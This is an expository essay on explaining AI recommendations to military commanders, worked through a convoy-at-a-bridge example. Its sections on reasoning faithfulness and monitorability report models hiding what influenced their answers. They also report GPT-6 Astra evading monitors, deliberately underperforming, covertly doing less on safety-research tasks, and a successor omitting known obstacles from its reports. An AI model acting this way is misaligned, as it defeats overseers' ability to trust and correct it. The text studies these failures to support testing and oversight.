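Each row goes to a different person. An intelligence officer may know about the luggage, and the drone's crew can say whether half an hour is realistic. The commander judges the last row.

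Changing one number at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. Suppose 7% of armed groups carry luggage and the drone needs 45 minutes. With either change alone, crossing would still be the better choice. Together, they lower the chance of evacuees to 86.5% and raise the break-even point to 87.5%, which makes using the drone better. An explanation should therefore also give the smallest plausible combination of changes that would reverse the choice.

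Who picks the alternative also matters. Crossing beats the north road by three hours and stays ahead as long as the chance of evacuees is above 60%. A display that showed only this comparison would be correct but would make crossing look much safer than it is. The machine should show the runner-up by default, and the commander should be able to name any other action for comparison.

A current language model could turn these figures into a clear paragraph within seconds. The figures should still come from the planner that ranked the actions, because a language model asked to explain the choice afterwards may give reasons that played no part in it.

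### What feature attribution leaves out

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a result. In a photograph, it may highlight the areas that most affected the label. One common version, the Shapley value, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the result.

The machine at the bridge started with a 50% probability of evacuees and had two reports about the vehicles. The report of cold engines left that probability unchanged, and the report of luggage raised it to 90%. The attribution is therefore 0 percentage points for the engines and 40 for the luggage, regardless of the order in which the reports arrive.

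From this, the commander learns that the whole rise from even odds depends on the luggage. Attribution can also expose a shortcut, such as when a program that assesses bridges from photographs relies mostly on the height of the river.

But the commander cannot use the attribution to decide whether to wait for the drone. Suppose the drone needs 30 minutes instead of 60. The luggage still contributes 40 points to the probability and the engines none. Crossing still takes 3 hours on average, down from 7 at even odds, so the luggage still accounts for the 4 hours saved. The drone option, however, now averages 2.9 hours and is the better choice. These attributions are the same for both recommendations, so they can't explain why the machine made one rather than the other.

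A designer could improve on this by attributing the difference between two actions to the inputs. At even odds crossing is 2 hours slower than the drone, and at 90% it is 0.4 hours faster, so the 2.4-hour change is attributed to the luggage. This explanation includes the alternative but not the probability at which the choice reverses. One can calculate the 83% from these numbers only if one knows that the averages change linearly with the probability. In a neural network they usually don't, so somebody has to change the input and run the machine again, much as Debrief did.

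### Splitting the hours into parts

Planners and learned agents usually rank actions by a single number, which can hide the trade-offs between them. Reward decomposition keeps the parts of that number separate so that the program can show each one. At the bridge, the number is the average time in hours, and it has three parts.

| Next action | Driving | Waiting for the drone | Danger from an armed group | Total |
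|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross now | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Send a drone first | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Take the north road | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The 1.0 in the danger column represents a 10% chance of an outcome counted as 10 hours worse than a quiet crossing. The commander can see that crossing saves 1.4 hours of waiting and driving but adds a danger that somebody counted as one hour. Most people would find that easier to judge than a total of 3.0 against 3.4. A commander who thinks the danger should count for more than 1.4 hours can reject the recommendation without disputing any of the facts.

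The method would be just as useful for the agents that trained on TigerClaw, where the score rises by ten points for each unit that crosses a bridge and falls by ten for each unit lost. A commander would want to know whether an expected score of 40 meant four units across and none lost, or seven across and three lost.

Reward decomposition shows only the parts of the reward that the designers put in. The table has no entry for the patients waiting in the town, or for the medical service's reputation if its trucks push through a crowd of refugees. Designers also have to keep the parts separate from the start, because an agent that has learned to predict only the total reward cannot split it. Its operators could still replay the plan many times in the simulator and count the losses.

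### When the commander and the machine have different facts

Sometimes a recommendation looks wrong because the commander and the machine are working from different facts. Model reconciliation looks for the smallest correction to the commander's model of the situation that would make the recommended plan the best in that model.

Suppose the commander believes that the drone needs only 15 minutes and that the chance of evacuees is 95%. Then the drone option averages 2.45 hours and crossing averages 2.5, so the recommendation to cross seems slightly wrong. The machine's file lists the drone as needing 60 minutes because the crew must first bring it forward. Correcting that one figure is enough to make crossing faster on average. The machine can leave out hundreds of other differences, such as the exact fuel level of each truck, because they do not affect the choice.

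The smallest correction can still mislead. After hearing about the drone, the commander still believes there is a 95% chance of evacuees, which gives crossing a lead of 42 minutes. The machine puts the chance at 90%, which gives a lead of only 24 minutes. The explanation was true, but it left the commander more confident than the machine's figures justify because it omitted a correction that counted against the recommendation. A better rule would be to report every difference that changes the lead by more than an agreed amount, whichever action it favours.

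The machine also needs information about the commander's beliefs, which it can get only from what people have told it or entered in the system. If it infers those beliefs wrongly, it will explain things the commander already knows.

The machine may be the one with the wrong facts. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019), a proposal from a research project sponsored by the US Army and the British Ministry of Defence, pairs explainability with "tellability". A machine is tellable if a person can give it information that changes its model. Preece and Cerutti expect this to matter most in places such as crowded cities, where data are sparse and local people know a great deal.

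A sergeant at the bridge might know that engineers have just opened a shortcut that cuts the trip by the north road to two and a half hours. The north road is then better than both other actions, so the machine's recommendation should change as soon as someone enters the new time. If the system has no place to enter it, the commander will have to redo the comparison by hand.

### Evidence for and against several explanations

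The methods so far all begin with a recommendation and then explain it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks this is often the wrong order. He imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you intend to do and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. In Miller's view, most explainable systems behave like Bluster. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, three chose Bluster, but this poll did not test which friend leads people to better decisions.

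Miller's deeper argument starts from how people explain something puzzling. They think of possible causes, look for evidence that distinguishes them, and settle on the one that fits best. At the bridge, the commander is trying to explain the parked vehicles. A recommendation to cross gives the commander a second thing to explain, the machine's reasons for making it, and the commander may spend the available time on that instead. Miller would have the machine help with the vehicles directly, by setting out the evidence for and against each explanation the commander considers plausible. He calls this evaluative AI.

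The benefit is largest when the commander thinks of something that isn't on the machine's list. There might be a rumour that an armed group has seized a convoy of civilian vans. Seized vans would still have their owners' luggage on the roof, so the luggage fits this explanation as well as it fits evacuees. If the commander considers a seized convoy only a tenth as likely beforehand as real evacuees, the probabilities after the luggage report are:

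| Explanation | Weight before the report | Share with luggage | Weight after | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuees | 1 | 45% | 0.450 | 82.6% |
| Armed group in its own vehicles | 1 | 5% | 0.050 | 9.2% |
| Armed group in seized vans | 0.1 | 45% | 0.045 | 8.3% |

The chance of evacuees is now just under the break-even point, so the drone is the faster choice. An explanation of the original recommendation would not have included this, because the machine had evaluated only two possibilities.

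Miller objects to contrastive explanations in particular because they give evidence for the recommendation and against the alternatives. A user who doubts the recommendation learns why an alternative isn't best but not why it might be right. This objection applies to an explanation that stops at "crossing is 24 minutes faster", but much less to one that includes the break-even points, since each describes a situation in which the drone would be the better choice.

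Evaluative AI also depends on someone raising the right explanation. If nobody in the column has heard the rumour, the machine will present evidence about two explanations and miss the third, unless it can suggest explanations of its own. Someone still has to check the shares in the table, which are assumptions. The approach also takes time. Miller recommends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. The bridge decision meets those conditions with ten hours of daylight left, but hardly with two and a half.

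A headquarters can combine approaches. The machine could first show the evidence on who is in the vehicles, and give its ranking of the three actions only when the commander asks. Experiments with users would be needed to find out whether people make better decisions this way.

### Military systems that explain themselves

Few public descriptions of such systems include a test of the explanations. The University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions* does include one, for a project that Tim Miller led with funding from Australian defence. His team used theories of how people understand complex situations to turn an AI system's decision process into explanations for military commanders. In a series of experiments, people who allocated resources with help from an AI planning agent performed better and trusted the agent more when they received explanations. The university's summary includes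 no figures and doesn't state whether any participants were officers. The better performance is the more useful result, because more trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy. Miller's later criticism is consistent with these results, since he accepts that explanations have helped in some studies but argues that they had little effect in many others.

Annemarie Burger and her co-authors, working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, modelled the behaviour of ground-based air defence operators. They used decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions that are easy to follow. The trees were meant to help trainees understand their own actions when an instructor reviews an exercise. They also built more precise but less explainable models for simulating operators in training. Both kinds of model fit the operators' behaviour reasonably well, but the benefit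 to trainees is still only hoped for.

The Dutch team also had trouble because the logged data differed from what the operator had perceived. This could affect any explanation that starts from a log. A tree might give an aircraft's speed as the reason an operator fired, even though the operator never looked at it.

Park and colleagues in South Korea propose an architecture that would automate planning from the incoming order to the choice of a plan, and they call explainable AI essential throughout. The system would justify each predicted outcome, show in which phase of the operation a plan gains or loses its advantage, and point out what may need adjusting. They do not report trying these features on commanders.

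One of their ideas would be easy to adopt. On their map of the enemy, solid lines mark units that sensors have observed, and dashed lines mark units whose positions the software has estimated from enemy doctrine and terrain. An officer could see at once which positions are inferred. At the bridge, a dashed symbol on the far bank would mean that nobody has seen an armed group there.

These systems also link many models in a chain, which makes their recommendations harder to explain. One program identifies vehicles in images, another combines reports into the enemy map, and a third plays out each plan against that map. An explanation of only the last step would begin with the map, so it would not reveal that the first program had mistaken a bus for a troop carrier. The explanation has to let an officer trace a predicted loss back to the unit on the map that causes it, and then to the original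 image.

Some military engineers doubt that explanations alone can justify reliance. In *Two Gaps That Need to be Filled in Order to Trust AI*, Nagy (2022) argues that a program that recommends courses of action must perform well in many wargames, and in live tests of the equipment it plans with, before it can be trusted. Without the live tests, the program could give the commander a well-reasoned comparison of crossing and waiting that relies on the manual's figure of one hour for a drone that needs three hours in the rain.

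## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A live test could show that the drone needs three hours in the rain, but not whether the machine's comparison of crossing and waiting influenced its recommendation. A language model might recommend crossing because the wording of the commander's question suggested a preference for it, and then give sensible reasons about luggage and driving times. An intelligence officer who checked the luggage would be checking a reason that had not influenced the recommendation.

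### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that produced the choice. It is plausible if it convinces its reader, whether or not it is faithful. For the network that judges bridges by the height of the river, "The river is low" would be a faithful explanation, but no engineer would accept it. "The deck shows no sag" would satisfy the engineer, but it would not be the real reason for the verdict. So people can't judge how faithful an explanation is by how much sense it makes.

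A planner that ranks actions by average hours can print the figures it compared, and those figures are its reasons. A language model has no such table of figures unless someone connects it to one. Most recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. That passage may not be the full basis of the answer, because the model generates each word from all the preceding text, including parts of the question that the reasoning never mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) also cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning as though they had not.

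One remedy is to have the model translate a question into a computer program and take the answer from the program. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this method, which comes from Lyu and colleagues. At the bridge, the model would fill in the hours and probabilities, and the planner would do the ranking. The ranking would then have a faithful explanation, but the commander still wouldn't know why the model had entered 5% for armed groups with luggage. Young adds that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into code. Working out what a superior meant by "secure" is reasoning of that kind.

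### Changing a factor and looking for it in the explanation

The basic test of faithfulness is to alter one factor, then check whether the choice changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. For example, an evaluator could give a model the bridge problem twice, adding the sentence "The brigade commander favours crossing" the second time.

| Does the recommendation change? | Does the explanation mention the factor? | What the evaluator can conclude |
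|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation disclosed this influence |
| Yes | No | The explanation left out something that affected the choice |
| No | Yes | The factor may be decoration, or the other reasons may have been enough without it |
| No | No | The factor probably had little effect in this case |

The third row is easy to misjudge. Suppose the model cites both the luggage and a call from the last village. Removing the luggage may not change the recommendation, because the call is enough, even if both reasons could be real. The evaluator has to remove them together as well as separately.

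Chance variation can also mislead evaluators, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a model recommends crossing in 60% of runs whatever the brigade commander favours, two runs will still differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Evaluators therefore need either many runs of each version or a setting that makes the model's output as repeatable as possible. Young used such a setting.

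*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) introduced this kind of test for chains of thought. According to Young, the researchers added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. Those models are now obsolete and had not gone through the later training that rewards extended reasoning. It was reasonable to hope that this training would make the written reasoning include what influenced the answer.

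### How often reasoning models disclose a hint

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, state the real reasons for their answers. According to Young's summary, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's in 39%. The reasoning tended to be longer when it left the hint out, so an officer should not take length as a sign of honesty. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

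Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did. A headquarters therefore can't assume that a model discloses its influences because another model does, or because it is bigger.

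Disclosure also varied widely with the type of hint. When the hint was an answer the user had suggested, the models disclosed it only 53.9% of the time. This is the hint a commander is most likely to give, for instance by writing "I am inclined to cross; what do you recommend?" Young also cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Cornish and Rogers, in which the model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

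These percentages depend on what counts as a disclosure. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for the user's suggestions, the classifiers' agreement was barely better than chance. The differences between models are more informative than any single figure.

An officer whose display shows only the final answer will probably miss most disclosures of the hint's influence. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a passage can contain the word "hint" without acknowledging that it influenced the answer. Asking the model directly may not recover the missing disclosures either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using it.

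*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted sentences such as "I should avoid Lincoln" in models' reasoning. The answers changed accordingly, almost always for the Qwen models and less reliably for DeepSeek-R1. But when the planted sentence was blatantly out of place, the models' later explanations almost never mentioned it. The written reasoning is worth keeping and checking because it influenced the answer, whereas an explanation requested later is new text that may not be connected to that reasoning.

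*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the hint test is too strict because reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, the commander's stated preference might lead the model to look harder for evidence in favour of crossing and notice the luggage. The luggage would then be a real reason, and the paragraph about it would be true but incomplete. This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't help the commander much, because they would take the recommendation as independent support for crossing when it partly repeats their own opinion.

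### GPT-6 Astra and the monitors

Developers also search models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well an observer, human or machine, can do this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors and endorsers from several laboratories, called the opportunity promising but possibly fragile. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. OpenAI found in March 2026 that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, a weakness that *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated as reassuring.

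Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The findings don't show that Astra would conceal its reasons from a commander who asked an ordinary question, but they do make a clean-looking chain of thought weaker evidence of those reasons than it was with the previous model.

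OpenAI later applied the basic test in a setting closer to ordinary use, changing only how the task was described. It gave Astra matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. According to results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden checklist under the safety description and about 16% under the capability description. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Marcus Williams, quoted in the same post, sees no evidence of strategy and suggests that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly. If he is right, a military planning task might trigger the same behaviour. An evaluator could check by giving the model the same routing problem twice, described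 once as a civilian convoy and once as a military one.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, cites OpenAI's documentation as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The newer model was also more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a serious fault in a system that briefs a commander.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much models can work out without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes increased how much models could work out without writing, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they write. Pachocki and colleagues concede that these two abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability,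 but they expect more capable models to be harder to monitor.

Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning they had first made less informative. A military buyer could ask a supplier for similar training but would still have to run the hint test, because reasoning can predict a recommendation perfectly without disclosing what prompted it.

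### What DARPA asks of explanations

Faithfulness is also part of a newer Pentagon research agenda. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university teams written with guidance from the National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls for "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that fit particular user roles and that researchers can verify. Researchers must also measure these explanations on benchmarks that resemble real missions.

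According to the guide, explanation methods should do more than report that a feature mattered. They should make testable causal claims about which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, how those mechanisms will behave under stress, and how their logic shifts during operation. An operator should be able to use these claims to predict the system's behaviour as well as to audit it. This is a higher standard than the hint test. If an explanation of the bridge recommendation met it, the commander could predict what the machine would recommend if the luggage were missing, and then test that prediction.

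DARPA warns that software that writes explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and so encourage too much trust. It wants such software paired with continuous verification. For agents that act over many steps, it asks for ways to trace goals, plans, tool use and changes to memory, because the cause of a failure may lie many steps earlier.

The guide presents all of this as open research questions and describes causal methods as academic proofs of concept, not yet robust tools. An officer who hears in late 2026 that a product already explains its true reasoning should ask to see the tests supporting that claim.

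### Tests that a headquarters can run

A headquarters can't inspect a commercial model's internal mechanisms, but it can run the basic test on its own decisions. Suppose evaluators give the model the bridge problem 100 times with no stated preference and 100 times with the brigade commander's preference included. The model recommends crossing 50 times in the first set and 80 times in the second, so the preference accounts for about 30 extra recommendations. If only 12 of the 80 explanations mention the preference, at least 18 or so of the recommendations depended on it without saying so. The staff should leave its own preferences out of the questions it gives the model, however well the model does on other tests.

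The evaluators should choose factors that vary in a headquarters, such as the rank of the person asking, the order in which the actions appear, or a remark about how the last column fared. They should also make the test cases look like ordinary work. DARPA's guide warns that capable agents can learn that they are in a test and game it, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

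The commander can do some of this testing during the operation by having the machine rerun the problem without the luggage report, or with the opposite preference, and comparing the recommendations. This doesn't require trusting the machine's explanation, and a few reruns take far less time than a drone flight. But reruns show only the effects of factors that somebody thought to change, so they will miss any influence that nobody suspected.

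### Plans that nobody can follow

Hill and Blair (2025), both US Army War College graduates or teachers, doubt that explanation can keep up with advanced machines. Their paper *Alien Oracles* opens with Grant's 1863 Vicksburg campaign, in which he defied military orthodoxy by cutting loose from his supply lines. Sherman expected disaster, but he followed orders and saw the plan succeed. Hill and Blair expect advanced AI to propose plans that look just as wrong to experienced officers.

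Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a machine's recommendation is, the less comprehensible it will be at first. A program that learns by playing against itself isn't bound by human habits, so it can find strategies that people would not consider. For the same reason, its choices don't rest on the principles and historical analogies that officers use to understand a plan. Hill and Blair's main example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Go masters initially took it for a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

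The machine may still give reasons, but Hill and Blair compare these to the story of Santa Claus, which satisfies a child as an explanation for the presents but is untrue. They argue that nobody under time pressure can tell a valid explanation from an invented one. They also think that training officers to be sceptical is not enough, because scepticism takes time. They cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed their decisions to question the system's logic. The commander must either act on a plan without understanding it or reject it and perhaps lose to an enemy who acts on its own machine's plan.

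The studies of written reasoning support them on the Santa Claus point. There is less evidence for the link between creativity and incomprehensibility. Sherman understood Grant's Vicksburg plan well enough to state exactly what he thought was wrong with it, so the plan was comprehensible even though it failed to persuade him. Move 37 came from a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A plan may also be easy to check even if it was hard to find. If a machine discovered after a billion simulations that the column should wait 40 minutes, the reason might be that the tide will have uncovered a ford by then.

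Some plans will probably get their advantage from thousands of small interactions, with no short reason to give. For such plans, Hill and Blair are right to ask what could justify reliance.

### Engineers and soldiers

Wood argued in 2024, with good reason, that explanation serves engineers more than soldiers in the field. An engineer who learns that a network relies on the river to judge bridges has weeks to confirm it and can retrain the network, while a commander who learns this in the field can only stop using it. Even in Full Spectrum Command, the answers that exposed departures from doctrine were more useful to the developers than to the captains.

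The case is stronger for explanations of how a machine works inside than for explanations of what a decision depends on. An engineer in another country who knows nothing about local armed groups can do little with "Cross, unless more than 9% of armed groups here carry luggage on the roof", but the column's intelligence officer may know a great deal about those groups. Soldiers need fewer explanations than engineers do, and they need ones that point to something they can check or change before the column moves.

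Explanations that only engineers see also help soldiers if the engineers use them to find faults and then state plainly where the machine should not be used.

### Two machines that agree

Hill and Blair propose replacing explanation with cross-checking between independently developed systems. They base this on artillery practice, where a mission goes ahead only if separately calculated firing data match within a tolerance. In "calibration by consensus", several AI systems analyse the same problem, and a recommendation is trusted when they converge on it. In "calibration by disagreement", conflicting recommendations alert a human that something needs attention. Only recommendations that pass the cross-check would reach the commander for action.

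How much agreement is worth depends on whether the systems fail together. Take two systems that choose between crossing and sending the drone, and suppose that each is wrong 10% of the time. Let e be that error rate and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if a mistake by one carries no information about the other and 1 if they always fail together. Then:

both wrong = e² + r × e(1 − e)

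both right = (1 − e)² + r × e(1 − e)

share of agreed answers that are wrong = both wrong ÷ (both wrong + both right)

| | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.5) | Identical errors (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81.0% | 85.5% | 90.0% |
| Both wrong | 1.0% | 5.5% | 10.0% |
| They disagree | 18.0% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% | 10.0% |

If two systems each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, 1.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 6.0% of agreed answers are wrong, five times the rate. The correlated pair also agrees more often, in 91% of cases instead of 82%, so a headquarters that judged the pairs by how rarely they disagreed would prefer the worse one.

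When the two systems in this example disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the disagreement doesn't help the commander choose between them. It becomes useful once somebody finds its cause. One system might assume that 5% of armed groups carry luggage on the roof and the other 12%, which would explain why one recommends crossing and the other recommends using the drone. To find that out, the staff needs a faithful account of at least the systems' assumptions, so the second half of the proposal still depends on explanation.

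The comparison with gunnery also fails there, because an observer who adjusts artillery fire sees where the shell landed relative to the target, whereas comparing two planners shows only how far they are from each other. Both may be badly wrong.

The proposal is weakest for the creative plans that prompted it. If only one system in five finds a brilliant plan, the consensus check will hold it back, much as a vote between Grant and Sherman would have held back the Vicksburg campaign. Hill and Blair could reply that the other systems only need to test the plan, not discover it. That would help if the systems don't all test it in the same flawed simulator.

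### Shared mistakes among language models

Errors by language models from different companies appear to be far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

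Models from the same developer, or with the same basic design, shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed. Buying the two best systems may therefore mean buying two that make many of the same mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two.

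The 60% is not a correlation of 0.5 or of anything else in the earlier formula. It measures whether two systems that have both failed choose the same wrong answer, which on a two-way choice they always do. With four options, both quantities matter, because two systems that are wrong in different ways at least disagree. Keeping each system's error rate at 10%, the share of agreed answers that are wrong would be:

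| How often two wrong systems choose the same wrong option | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (chance) | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 60% (as in Kim and colleagues) | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| 87% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

The 87% comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that failed a question usually chose the same attractive wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but no way of counting votes could identify it. Law exams are very different from military command, and a vote that includes weak models is not the same as agreement between two strong ones. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that consensus improves reliability by itself.

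Kim and colleagues also measured something closer to the correlation in the formula. They had twenty models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared how the models' ratings differed from a human's. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that may reflect quirks of the human ratings, since both models would differ from an odd rating in the same direction. But the result makes 0.5 look like a reasonable value to plan for until somebody measures the systems in question.

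Using one model to grade another has the same problem. When Kim and colleagues used a model as a judge, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

### What would make two systems independent

Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data for the two systems. That isn't enough if both systems receive the same reports. Suppose a shared map misleads both systems in 5% of cases, they otherwise err independently, and each has a total error rate of 10%. Then 5.8% of their agreed answers are wrong, almost as many as if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, even though the programs have nothing in common. Artillery calculations have the same weakness, since two careful calculations from the same wrong grid reference will agree on the wrong place.

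An enemy can produce such cases on purpose, for example by tying suitcases to the roofs, which will mislead every planner that relies on the roof camera. Two suppliers may also have built their products on the same commercial language model without the headquarters knowing, so a buyer should ask which model each product uses.

Evaluators can measure the correlation between the two systems' errors by giving both the same cases with known answers and counting how many both get wrong. If each system errs in 10% of 200 two-way choices, both should be wrong in about two cases if their errors are independent, and in about eleven if the correlation is 0.5. The cases should include false reports and deception, because a test with perfect inputs will make the systems look more independent than they will be in the field.

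At the bridge, a second planner that also recommends crossing adds little if it reads the same camera image as the first. Its agreement would be worth more if it didn't see the image and instead used different evidence, such as the last village's account of which families left that morning.

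## Testing whether explanations improve the commander's decisions

A second planner with its own evidence can improve the recommendation, but the commander still has to decide whether to follow it. Explanations are supposed to improve that decision. Even faithful ones may not, because the commander has no time to read them or finds them so persuasive that nobody phones the last village.

To test whether explanations help, an evaluator has to compare how often the commander and the machine reach the right decision together with how often each is right alone. Commanders' ratings of their trust in the machine are a poor substitute, because trust can rise while decisions get worse.

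### Catching errors without rejecting good advice

Suppose a machine recommends either crossing or sending the drone, and is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. A commander reviews every recommendation, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and overrules 5% of the right ones. This adds 60 right decisions and removes 45, leaving 915, or 91.5%. If the commander overrules 10% of the right recommendations instead, the review removes 90 right decisions and the total falls to 870, or 87%, which is below the 90% the headquarters would get by accepting every recommendation without review.

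In general:

joint accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | The share of the machine's recommendations that are right |
| c | The share of wrong recommendations that the commander catches and corrects |
| w | The share of right recommendations that the commander wrongly overrules |

The commander improves on the machine if the corrected errors, (1 − a)c, outnumber the spoiled correct answers, aw. Dividing both by w(1 − a) gives the condition:

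c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

| Machine's accuracy | How many times as often the commander must overrule wrong answers as right ones | Most wrong overrules allowed if the commander catches 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 40% |
| 75% | 3 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

A commander who corrects 60% of a machine's errors but wrongly overrules 10% of its correct answers would raise accuracy from 75% to 82.5% with one machine, but lower it from 90% to 87% with a better one. A staff that learned to question an early version of a system may therefore make decisions less accurate by questioning a more accurate successor just as often.

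Comparing the pair with only the commander or only the machine can hide this. If the commander alone is right 80% of the time, the pair's 87% looks like a gain of seven points, and a trial that only compared commanders with and without the machine would appear successful.

The formula assumes two possible actions, so rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one. With three actions, a commander may see that crossing is wrong and then pick the north road when the drone was better. If the replacement is right only two-thirds of the time, catching 60% of errors corrects 40% of them, and the 91.5% in the first example drops to 89.5%.

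Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, although at the bridge some waste more time than others. Suppose the machine always recommends crossing, which is right in the 90% of cases where the vehicles carry evacuees. Sending the drone instead saves five hours if the group is armed and wastes one hour if it isn't. The commander who catches 60% of errors (c = 0.6) and wrongly overrules 10% of correct answers (w = 0.1) saves an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.30 hours and wastes 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. The column gains about 13 minutes on average, even though accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. A trial should therefore report c and w separately, so that each headquarters can weigh them by the consequences of its own mistakes.

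### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias lowers c, because a person who accepts the machine's output too readily catches few errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of omission, where the user does nothing because the machine raises no alarm, and errors of commission, where the user acts on wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises w. It leads people to reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes disaster as a case of aversion, because the crew set aside correct output from the Aegis system.

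Automation bias gets worse as machines become more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A commander using a machine that is right 99% of the time must therefore distinguish its rare mistakes from its correct outputs, with little practice at finding them.

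In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and varied whether the advice was right.

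People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were more prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. An introductory briefing on AI could therefore make officers more credulous, although the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not teach anyone.

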